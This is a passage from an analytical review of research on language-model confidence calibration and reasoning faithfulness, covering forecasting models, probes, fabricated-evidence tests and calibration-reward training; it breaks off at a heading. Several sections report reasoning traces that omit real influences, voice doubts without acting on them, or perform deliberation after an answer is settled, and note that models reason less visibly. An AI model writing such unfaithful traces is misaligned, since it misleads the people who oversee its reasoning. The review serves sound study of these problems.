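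Semantic entropy needs about ten short answers per question, so it normally uses around fourteen times as many tokens as a bare confidence rating. The table compares the methods at roughly equal token counts. Each cell gives the AUROC, with accuracy in brackets.

| Questions | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Stated confidence, about 220 tokens | Semantic entropy, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
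| All | 0.56 (39%) | 0.72 (55%) | 0.88 (37%) |
| Fact retrieval | 0.66 (51%) | 0.84 (53%) | 0.89 (47%) |
| Mathematics | 0.59 (27%) | 0.73 (56%) | 0.86 (25%) |

With a short reasoning trace, stated confidence does almost as well as semantic entropy on factual questions. On mathematics, it needed about 3,500 tokens to come close, perhaps because the model has to work through much of a solution before a rival answer can appear. The AUROCs are not strictly comparable, since each method is scored on its own set of answers. On mathematics, semantic entropy had to identify the 25% of problems that the model can solve without any working, which may well be an easier task.

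### What a poor score without reasoning shows

Podolak and Verma's semantic entropy results suggest that the model has latent information about its uncertainty, although they take the size of the improvement as a sign that it has none. The ten sampled answers also came without reasoning, and their spread detected errors with an AUROC of 0.88. Sampling reveals a spread that, for a one-word answer, is already present in the token probabilities. The model seems to lack a way to use that information when it writes its confidence score. Podolak and Verma come close to this reading when they call for work on exposing "the uncertainty already latent in these models".

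The 0.56 is also low for this model. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, cut off the same model's reasoning at the start and got an AUROC of 0.69 on the trivia questions in TriviaQA. A model trained to reason at length rarely answers without reasoning, and the unfamiliar format could account for some of its poor ratings. Probing its activations just before it writes a rating without reasoning first would test more directly for a hidden signal.

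### A second model reads the trace

If the confidence comes from the trace, a reader who sees only the trace should be able to reconstruct that confidence. Podolak and Verma gave the traces to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which first listed the answers DeepSeek had considered. In the Fitzwilliam example, the trace mentions London and Oxford before settling on Cambridge. GPT-4o-mini then predicted which of the listed answers DeepSeek would give, and the researchers used the entropy of this prediction as an uncertainty score.

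With 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the reader's score detected DeepSeek's errors about as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (AUROCs of 0.841 and 0.851). Both did worse with shorter traces, and with no trace the two scores were only weakly related. We would expect this pattern if the trace supplies the confidence.

But even with the full trace, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57. Two scores can detect errors equally well and still rank the answers differently. Suppose answers A and B are right and C and D are wrong. If one score ranks them A, B, C, D from most to least certain and the other ranks them B, A, D, C, both have an AUROC of 1, yet their rank correlation is 0.6. The matching AUROCs therefore don't show that the reader recovered DeepSeek's number. The correlation of 0.57 doesn't prove that the number has a hidden second source either, because entropy over answers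 and a percentage are different quantities, and a model that often writes 95% produces many ties that a reader can't reproduce.

The reader may also have detected errors without relying on the trace. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) used the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to its own answers as a confidence score for GPT-4's answers. This score detected GPT-4's errors with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4's stated confidence, although Llama had seen neither GPT-4's answers nor any reasoning. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. In the DeepSeek experiment, the prompt for listing candidates included an instruction to add the correct answer. If the reader knew that answer and the trace was leading to a different one, the list would contain a rival that DeepSeek might never have considered. The reader also listed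 candidates from the full trace, even when it made its prediction from only the beginning.

Even a perfect reader wouldn't show that the trace is the only source of the confidence score. An internal evaluation like the one Gemma stored at the line break could produce both the doubts in the trace and the low score. This possibility matters more as models rely less on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, up to problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

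### Which parts of the reasoning matter

Changing the reasoning trace and asking for the confidence again is a better test of whether the text affects the number. Yoon and colleagues did this as part of a larger comparison of six reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same base. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. For example, on one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Qwen3 should give the cleanest comparison because it can reason or not with the same weights, but its printed thinking-mode scores are identical to QwQ's on all six sets, so one model's scores are probably a copying error.

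For the editing test, the researchers used the same DeepSeek model as Podolak and Verma. GPT-4.1 rewrote the DeepSeek model's traces to remove either the hedges, such as "I think" and "maybe", or every passage that didn't directly support the final answer. In another version, the researchers cut the part where the model discusses its own confidence. NonambigQA is a set of short factual questions.

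| Trace given to the model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No discussion of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the trace hurt calibration the most. With only a one-sided argument for the answer left, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no trace at all. Its AUROC was still somewhat higher than with no trace, so even one-sided reasoning helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Removing explicit discussion of confidence made little difference.

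These edits show that the text of the trace affects the confidence score, but the model may also have had other information. The edits probably exaggerate the effect the trace has in ordinary use, because anyone who reads an argument with every objection deleted will be too confident. A trace that never contained objections may be different, because the model might have had no serious alternative to consider.

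Without hedges, the model became overconfident but separated right answers from wrong ones better. This was mostly because it rated nearly all its TriviaQA answers at either 95% or 65%, and the 95% answers were generally right. Hedges therefore lower the model's stated confidence, but not always on the answers where it should be lower. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found something similar in 15,282 traces from 15 models. Training models to think made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgments were often unrelated to whether the answer was correct, and sometimes went with wrong answers.

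The benefit doesn't depend on special training, because ordinary models also improved when Yoon and colleagues gave them three of DeepSeek's traces as examples. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

### When more reasoning makes errors look surer

Shrivastava and colleagues reported the opposite effect in 2023. One of their 24 prompts asked models to reason about their confidence before stating it, and they remark in an appendix that this reasoning tended to reinforce overconfidence by justifying wrong answers. They give no figures, and the models are long out of date.

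Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with low, medium and high reasoning effort. Calibration improved where more effort made the answers more accurate. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy hardly improved and ECE rose.

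Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. This is what we would expect if the models used the extra reasoning to defend their answers. However, the set leaves out every error that extra reasoning corrected, and the researchers don't report AUROC. If confidence in right answers rose by more than 7 points, the ratings could have become more useful overall.

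The results fit together reasonably well if the early part of a trace does most of the good. Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning at all, whereas even Mei and colleagues' lowest setting allowed some. Yoon and colleagues also tried adding "Wait," to finished traces, and this didn't reliably improve calibration. Perhaps a model soon runs out of serious alternatives on a factual question, and further text mostly adds support for the answer it has chosen. (Miao and Ungar's "reasoning contamination effect" is not evidence for this, since they measured it before the model had written anything.)

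Newer models still show the problem in some cases. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), confidence stated after solving was often better than confidence stated before. But on logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 after, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. As Finlay and colleagues pointed out, the two ratings measure different things. Still, the second should be easier because the model can use its finished answer.

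Reasoning harms the calibration of token probabilities more clearly. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning worsened it in most settings for models that work with images, but improved the calibration of agreement among samples in all sixteen comparisons. Token probabilities probably get worse because a trace ending in "so the answer is 12" makes the token "12" almost certain, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Kumaran makes the related point that in text models the uncertainty is spread along the trace instead of concentrated in the answer.

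Mei and colleagues also gave each trace to a fresh session of the same model and asked how likely the original answer was to be correct. A neutral request made calibration slightly worse on average. Asking the model to find flaws in the reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude more overconfident. The same trace can therefore lead to quite different confidence scores, depending on the request and the model.

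### Predicting the direction of a change of mind

If a model uses its reasoning to defend its first impression, its beliefs should tend to move further in the direction they already lean. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for this without needing to know the right answers. Suppose a forecaster says 70% and expects that thinking it over will bring the figure to 80%. It should then say 80% at once. For a forecaster who weighs evidence fairly, the expected change is zero whatever the starting belief:

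E[Δb | b₀ = p] = 0 for every p, where Δb = b₁ − b₀

Here b₀ is the belief before reasoning and b₁ the belief after it. Probability theorists call this the martingale property. To measure departures from it, He and colleagues fit a straight line to many questions:

Δb = β₀ + M × b₀ + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Suppose four forecasts start at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and reasoning changes them by −6, −2, +2 and +6 points. The low forecasts fall and the high ones rise, each by a fifth of its distance from 50%, so M is 0.2. If the changes were +10, −10, −10 and +10 points instead, M would be 0, even though each change is larger.

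He and colleagues applied the score to questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, using six models and three system prompts. With step-by-step reasoning, all 18 scores were positive and 15 were statistically significant. The average was 0.037. GPT-4o without a system prompt scored 0.002, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.076. A prompt that told models to stick to their initial view usually raised the score. When a model instead debated a copy of itself, none of the forecasting scores differed significantly from zero.

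The scores look small because they apply to a single step of reasoning. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.034 without a system prompt. If that effect compounded over ten steps around an average of 50%, a forecast of 70% would drift to about 78% without any evidence to justify the change.

A positive score can come from unfair weighing of evidence, but it can also come from starting probabilities that are too close to 50%. If a model starts at 70% on events that happen 90% of the time, fair reasoning will on average move it upward. That movement should make forecasts more accurate, but He and colleagues found that setups with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. Setups with a score near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, and those near 0.04 did worse. This is a correlation across setups, and in some of them the model was told to keep its first view, so it doesn't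 show that the drift caused the errors.

Measuring the starting belief is a more serious difficulty. GPT-4o estimated the belief at each step from the text, since the models didn't state probabilities themselves. Random errors in these estimates would lower the score, because overestimating the starting belief makes the later change look too low. But a systematic error could raise it. A model that already strongly favors "yes" may open with a cautious survey of the issues, which GPT-4o rates at 60%, and end with a firm conclusion, which it rates at 85%. The model's wording would have become firmer while its belief stayed the same. Forcing the model to state a probability before it reasons, as one group did with a forecasting model, measures the starting belief more directly.

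## A forecasting model tested by removing and faking its evidence

Sarfati and colleagues, who made a forecasting model state a probability before reasoning, also changed the news articles in its prompt and checked whether its reasoning changed with them. They published this study, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, in July 2026. They are from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and Eternis, which built the forecasting models they tested. Goodfire's AI research platform ran the experiments autonomously with feedback from people, so the study also advertises both companies' products.

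### The forecasting task

Each question asks for a short answer, such as which court will hold a rapper's first hearing on a terror charge. The prompt usually includes passages from about five news articles. The model reasons, names an answer and states the probability that the answer is right. The prompt also explains how the stated probability p affects the score:

score = −(1 − p)² if the answer is right, −1 − p² if it is wrong

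When the stated probability p is 0.8, a right answer scores −0.04 and a wrong one −1.64. The average score is highest when p equals the answer's chance of being right, so an answer with a 60% chance scores best at p = 0.6.

The questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset that *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) built from news stories. The paper warns that the press reports some events late, which makes them easier to "predict". Such leaks matter here because the Eternis model with 8 billion parameters was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer, compared with 26% to 33% when they didn't. Overall, the model was right about 37% of the time and stated an average confidence of about 50%.

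### Removing one article

Sarfati and colleagues took 354 questions with at least one article and removed the articles one at a time. For each shortened prompt, they averaged the stated probability over three responses and compared it with the same average for the full prompt. The probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of the 1,303 comparisons, and in 107 of those 460 (23%) the reasoning text showed no change.

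Unlike the word-insertion tests, which look for a particular word in the explanation, this test measures whether the text as a whole becomes different:

change in text = similarity among full-prompt traces − similarity between full-prompt and shortened-prompt traces

Each similarity is the average of two scores, the share of distinct words that two texts have in common and how closely their sequences of characters match. If the three full-prompt traces have an average similarity of 0.40 to each other and 0.34 to the traces written without the article, the change is 0.06. If the second figure were 0.41, the change would be −0.01, which counts as no change.

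Subtracting the ordinary variation between traces is sensible, but zero is an awkward cutoff. If removing an article had no effect on the text, chance would put about half of the pairs above zero and half below. The 107 pairs could therefore be half of about 214 in which the text didn't really change. They could also include pairs in which chance hid a small real change.

The measure also compares wording rather than reasons. A trace can change from "likely" to "unlikely" and keep nearly all its other words. If three of five articles report the same poll, removing one may lower the model's confidence while the poll reasonably remains in the trace. A more direct test would check whether the original trace cited the article that affected the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues recorded citations by name or title, but the 23% comes from the similarity measure.

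Another problem is that the probability applies to whichever answer the model gives. If the model assigns 60% to one court with the article and 60% to a different court without it, the recorded shift is zero even though its predicted court has changed.

### How much of the shift is noise

The model samples its text at random, so its stated probability varies even when the prompt stays the same. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of three runs has a standard deviation of 0.10/√3, or about 0.058. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.058 × √2, or about 0.08, which is larger than the threshold of 0.05. With normally distributed noise, 54% of such differences would exceed the threshold even if no article had any influence.

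Only 35% of pairs passed (460 of 1,303), so the typical variation must be smaller than in this example. But a standard deviation of about 0.066 for single runs would be enough to produce that pass rate by chance.

The researchers partly address this by generating the full-prompt responses afresh through the same pipeline as the others, which rules out differences in software or settings. This doesn't remove random variation, because the fresh responses vary too. They corrected the text measure for this variation but not the threshold for the probability. They expected the shifts to stand out from ordinary sampling variation but don't report whether they did. The three full-prompt responses for each question would have allowed a rough estimate of that variation. All the articles for a question are also compared with the same three responses, so one unusually high average could make every article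 look influential.

If an article had no real influence, the reasoning omitted nothing by not mentioning it. The 23% is therefore weak evidence of how often the model's reasoning omits a real influence. It would help to know the figure at a higher threshold of 0.10 or 0.20, where noise should account for fewer of the pairs.

### Adding a false article

In the test with faked evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions. It then judged whether the forecaster's reasoning cited the article and whether the reasoning accepted it.

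| | Reasoning cites the article | Reasoning doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast follows the article | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Forecast doesn't follow it | 14.7% | 1.6% |

Fake articles easily misled the forecaster, but it usually cited them. Using an article without citing it was somewhat more common among individual responses (46 of 1,227, or 3.8%) than among questions, because a question counts as citing the article if any of its three responses does.

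Sarfati and colleagues caution that the rates for removal and addition have different denominators. The addition measure is also easier to satisfy, because a single mention of the false article counts as openness, even if the reasoning routinely goes through every article. In the removal test, the whole reasoning trace has to differ by more than its usual variation.

The false article is also designed to point to a particular wrong answer, so it makes a claim that the other articles lack, whereas a genuine article often repeats what the others report. The model can hardly follow the false article without discussing that claim. Because false articles tend to move the forecast a lot, noise creates fewer apparent cases of influence among them. The gap between 23% and 2.5% therefore doesn't show that the model's explanations leave out the influence of real news and mention that of fake news.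 A fair comparison would need the same judge for both and only articles with similar effects.

Newer models are also swayed by fabricated evidence and usually cite it openly. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave current models from five companies a set of five passages that included one fabricated article. On stock questions, the article reversed 82% of the forecasts that had originally pointed the other way. A repeat run without the article reversed only 17%, which is the kind of noise check the removal test needed. In a sample of forecasts from three of the models, 95% of the rationales cited the fabricated event as the reason, and about 6% included doubts that it was real.

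Yet the article changed the decision in only 60% of those forecasts, so in at least a third of them the rationale gave the invented event as the reason for a decision the model also made without it. Those rationales could still be faithful, since a new reason can replace an old one that supported the same decision. But a reader can't tell from a rationale, even one that openly cites its evidence, whether the forecast would be different without that evidence.

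Removing the evidence that a model cites tests whether its forecast depends on that evidence. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) asked two models to state the probability that a clinical trial would be completed and to quote up to five passages from the trial's protocol as evidence. Shen then deleted the quoted passages and asked again. For 37% of 250 protocols, deepseek-v4-flash gave the same probability. Deleting the cited passages changed its forecasts 1.4 times as much as deleting random passages of the same length. The ratio for GPT-5.6-terra was 1.2.

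The true ratios are probably somewhat higher, because random variation adds to both changes and pulls the ratio toward 1. Models also tend to give round numbers, which can hide a small shift. On a different task, estimating how many people a trial would enroll, the ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9. Still, much of the evidence these models cited when forecasting completion seems to have affected their forecasts little more than the text around it did.

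### The probe and the stated probability

Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on the 8-billion-parameter model's activations to predict whether each answer would turn out to be right. They did the same for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis, 8 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
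| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

The Eternis model was overconfident when it stated probabilities above 50%. Answers it rated at 93% were right 70% of the time, and answers it rated at 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe was much better calibrated but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adjusting the model's stated probabilities with a curve fitted to past results, which would lower 93% to about 70% and 75% to about 44%, could probably calibrate them as well as the probe did. In one of the study's mathematics tests, on a model trained to state its confidence, this kind of adjustment gave a slightly lower ECE (0.125) than the probe (0.143).

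These results therefore don't support the conclusion that the Eternis model's activations hold more information than it states. The evidence is better for GLM-4.5-Air, whose probe also had the higher AUROC and kept that advantage after the researchers removed traces that had already mentioned a probability. A similar check on GLM-4.7-Flash left an advantage too small to distinguish from zero.

A probe that read the Eternis model's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe's output at that point is the same for every attempt at a question, so it can only rank questions, not attempts at the same question. It may largely be detecting whether the articles contain the answer, which greatly affects accuracy.

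### The probe as a check on the reasoning

The researchers then used a similar probe to look for influences that the text had left out. Across all removals and additions, the size of the shift in the probe's reading had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the shift in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. Changes in the reasoning text had a correlation of only 0.215, but that figure covers only removals. The probe's figure also includes the added false articles, which may be easier to track because their effects are larger.

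The 107 pairs with unchanged reasoning are a better test. In these, the probe's reading moved by an average of 0.065 and went in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. So something inside the model had usually changed along with the stated probability.

But the removed article may not have caused it. The study's main calibrated probe reads activations late in the reasoning. If this one did too, its reading and the stated probability both depended on the same randomly sampled text, and both could fall if that text happened to focus on a doubt. The probe moved less in the silent pairs (0.065) than in other pairs with equally large shifts in stated probability (0.088). Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model processes the two kinds of case differently. The gap could also arise if more of the silent shifts were noise in the model's choice of number, which came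 after the text that the probe had read.

Reading the probe at the end of the prompt would avoid this problem, because the model hasn't sampled anything by then. If the reading there still moved in the same direction as the stated probability, the article would be the only plausible cause.

The researchers' name for the probe, "lie detector," overstates what it does. The probe estimates whether an answer is right, but it doesn't recognize false statements or identify the article behind a shift. Using it as they did requires running the model with and without the article, and comparing the two stated probabilities already shows the shift. The probe adds some evidence that something inside the model shifts too.

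### Answering before reasoning

For the last experiment, the team used a larger Eternis model with 32 billion parameters. They inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt, which forced the model to give its answer and confidence immediately. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning. The table shows the rank correlation between the average confidences with and without reasoning, and how often the forced answer matched the most common answer after reasoning.

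| Questions | Correlation of confidence | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 0.78 | 56% |

Reasoning raised accuracy on the main test set by only 1.9 percentage points, although it changed the answer on a third of the questions. Most of the changes must therefore have replaced one wrong answer with another, or been corrections offset by new errors. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases. Using the forced answers to decide when to skip the reasoning cut the generated text by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

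The correlation of 0.90 is easy to overread because, as Finlay and colleagues point out, confidence before reasoning and confidence after it measure different things. For a perfectly calibrated model, the second averages out to the first over the possible reasoning z and answers ŷ to a question x:

E[P(correct | x, z, ŷ) | x] = P(correct | x)

If a model solves a problem in four attempts out of ten, a perfect judge's ratings after each attempt would average 40%, but they would be far more useful than a constant rating of 40%. Across many questions with different success rates, the average ratings before and after reasoning would correlate perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning hardly affects how confident the model is, on average, on one question compared with another, but reasoning could still change its confidence in each answer.

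The model's stated confidence stayed stable while its answers changed, which also suggests that the confidence depends more on the question than on the answer. Similarly, Seo and colleagues found that smaller models gave nearly the same rating to different answers.

### Unfaithful or only redundant

If the model could have stated a number before it reasoned, it didn't need the reasoning to produce that number. Whether the reasoning is also unfaithful depends on what determined the number. Suppose the model reads a poll, arrives at 70% while processing the prompt, and then writes a trace that cites the poll and ends at 70%. The trace didn't help produce the number, but it correctly names the cause. If the 70% came from a betting price instead, the same trace would be unfaithful. Forced answering can't distinguish these cases because it gives the same result in both.

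Combining the study's two methods would separate whether the reasoning is useful from whether it is faithful. If removing an article changed the forced probability, the article must have affected the early forecast. Normal reasoning that cited the article would then be redundant but faithful, while reasoning that omitted it would be neither useful for the forecast nor a full account of it. The forced probability should also vary less, because no long stretch of randomly sampled text comes before it. However, Sarfati and colleagues ran the removals on the 8-billion-parameter model and the forced answers on the 32-billion-parameter one.

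*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that shares authors with the forecasting study, takes a harsher view of redundancy. It calls reasoning "performative" if a model keeps deliberating in writing after it has settled on an answer. The researchers used probes and forced answers to track DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) as they answered multiple-choice questions. On a mostly factual test, both methods could usually identify the final answer near the start of the reasoning, well before a second model reading the trace could. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged gradually, at about the same rate in DeepSeek-R1's activations as in its text.

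One example is a question about the term "New World Order". A probe assigned more than 90% probability to DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. Even if every reason in such a trace is sound, the trace makes the question look more open than it was. Similarly, someone who reads a forecaster's comparison of three scenarios will assume that the comparison produced the final 60%.

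Some hesitation is genuine, however. Changes of direction, such as backtracking, were about twice as common per step in traces where the probe didn't show high confidence throughout. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also found that models often switched from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, usually well before the reasoning ended. Further steps left that answer's probability unchanged. The steps before the switch may affect the answer even when most of the later ones don't.

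Redundant reasoning can still be useful to a reader. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, outside predictors often wrongly expected a model to change its answer when a detail of the question changed. Reading the model's explanation roughly halved this error. An explanation can help in this way whether the model worked out its answer in the text or before writing it.

### Doubts that don't always count

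A trace can also mislead by including a consideration that had little effect. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, a study from Amazon in June 2026, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one scenario, an analyst estimates that a company keeps 75% of its customers, and the other sources give figures that average 46%. The researchers measured how far the model moved toward the analyst:

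source preference = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

An estimate of 65% gives (65 − 46) / (75 − 46), or about 0.66.

Some versions of the analyst's message had impossible statistics. One gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts, when the correct interval is roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. When asked to review this claim by itself, all six models nearly always spotted the flaw. In the chat, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in only 15% of its traces, and it still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those traces. In one trace, the model called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure as the most methodologically rigorous and adopted it unchanged.

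Across three scenarios, Opus's source preference was 0.67 when the statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect such flaws but don't use this ability when they combine sources. Their results for individual scenarios support this less clearly. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on customer retention estimates. If all four had equal influence, the analyst's share would be 25%.

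| Model | No statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% |

The first three models gave the impossible statistics no more credit than no statistics at all, as a careful reader would. In the marketing scenario, the models fully credited the impossible figure, but they had rarely recognized that flaw even in isolation. The public health scenario best supports the paper's conclusion, because five of the six models usually recognized that flaw in isolation, yet all six gave the analyst more influence when the figure was impossible than when it was valid.

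The retention results also suggest that models discounted the interval without writing so. Sonnet questioned the interval in 29% of traces and declined to endorse the analyst in about half of those, or 15% of all traces, yet the analyst's share of influence fell by a third. This is only suggestive, because traces that voiced a doubt and then endorsed the analyst may still have given the figure somewhat less weight. If models did discount the interval without saying so, the experiment contains unwritten doubts that affected the estimate as well as written ones that did not.

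The main pattern was similar with reasoning switched on and off in the four models that allow both. This resembles the forecasting result, since the models seem to weigh the sources before they write about them. But when the written doubt has no effect, the reasoning is misleading as well as redundant, because a reader will reasonably assume that the model took the doubt into account.

### Larger models and search

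The results on false articles generalize best beyond the small Eternis models, because Zhang and Stadie found similar behavior in much stronger ones. The calibration results hold for at least the two GLM models. Early answers may be even more common in large models. Boppana and colleagues compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters on the factual test and found that probes could generally identify the final answer earlier in larger models. Their results on science questions suggest that this may not hold for every task. Forecasts that need a long calculation might behave more like those questions than like factual recall.

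The forced-answer result is unlikely to apply directly to systems that search the web while they reason. The Eternis model had all its evidence in the prompt, so it could produce its forecast before it wrote any reasoning. A system that finds the decisive article on its fifth search can't have used it before then. Its reasoning after the last search might still be redundant, which a researcher could test by forcing an answer right after that search.

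The 23% figure has the least support as a finding about other models, because of the noise and because none of these studies repeated the removal test on a stronger model's reasoning. Outside researchers can't run that test on every model. Pradhan and Goley had to leave GPT-5.4 out of their trace analysis because its API doesn't return the reasoning. For such a model, outside researchers can compare the forecast only with the rationale it gives.

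## Training models to explain and state their uncertainty

The scoring rule in the Eternis forecaster's prompt favors a model that answers correctly and states an honest probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the same rule, shifted by a constant, to train a model with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model must write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence, so it learns to produce both together.

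In reinforcement learning, a model generates many responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For reasoning models, the score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same score as a well-founded answer, and expressing certainty in every answer doesn't lower the model's score.

### The reward and why honesty pays

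An RLCR response has four parts in a fixed order: reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence from 0 to 1. In one example, the model has to give the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, but the researchers have removed the paragraphs needed to answer. The model reasons that Sernas appeared in French and Italian films and answers "French". In its analysis, it notes that no paragraph gives his nationality and that he might be Italian, and it then states a confidence of 0.4. A model trained only on correctness answered "American" to the same question.

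The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows that the average reward falls by the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the true probability. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.49 for stating 0.7, 0.45 for stating 0.5 and 0.40 for stating 1.0. The highest possible average reward, p², rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

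This second property depends on how much the squared error counts. If it counts double, a model that states its true chance of being right, p, earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%. The model can then do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with this doubled penalty in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. On the hardest questions in a set with missing paragraphs, its accuracy was 9.6%, compared with 20.3% for training with RLCR's weights and 21.0% for training only on correctness. On one set of mathematics problems, the model trained with the doubled penalty got almost nothing right.

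### Accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. The table also includes a second model trained to judge the first one's answers.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE | AUROC |
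|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the confidence on HotpotQA well calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Unlike the steering repairs, it needs no probe to supply the confidence. It was less good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a Brier score of 0.21 compared with about 0.24 for a constant confidence of 62.1%. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, RLCR again matched the accuracy of ordinary training, at about 73%, and cut ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10.

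The average ECE of 0.21 on other question sets seems to combine overconfidence on some with underconfidence on others. The model answered 12% of SimpleQA's obscure questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.34, and 91% of CommonsenseQA's questions, with an ECE of 0.30. If it was overconfident throughout SimpleQA and underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% and 61% respectively. Its confidence would then be only about 15 points higher on CommonsenseQA, although its accuracy was 79 points higher. The model learned to be less certain, but outside its training questions its confidence only partly tracked its accuracy.

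The benefit also varies between models. On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to abstain below an accuracy target set by the user. At 30 billion parameters, their model was overconfident less often than one trained with RLCR.

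### Nothing grades the analysis

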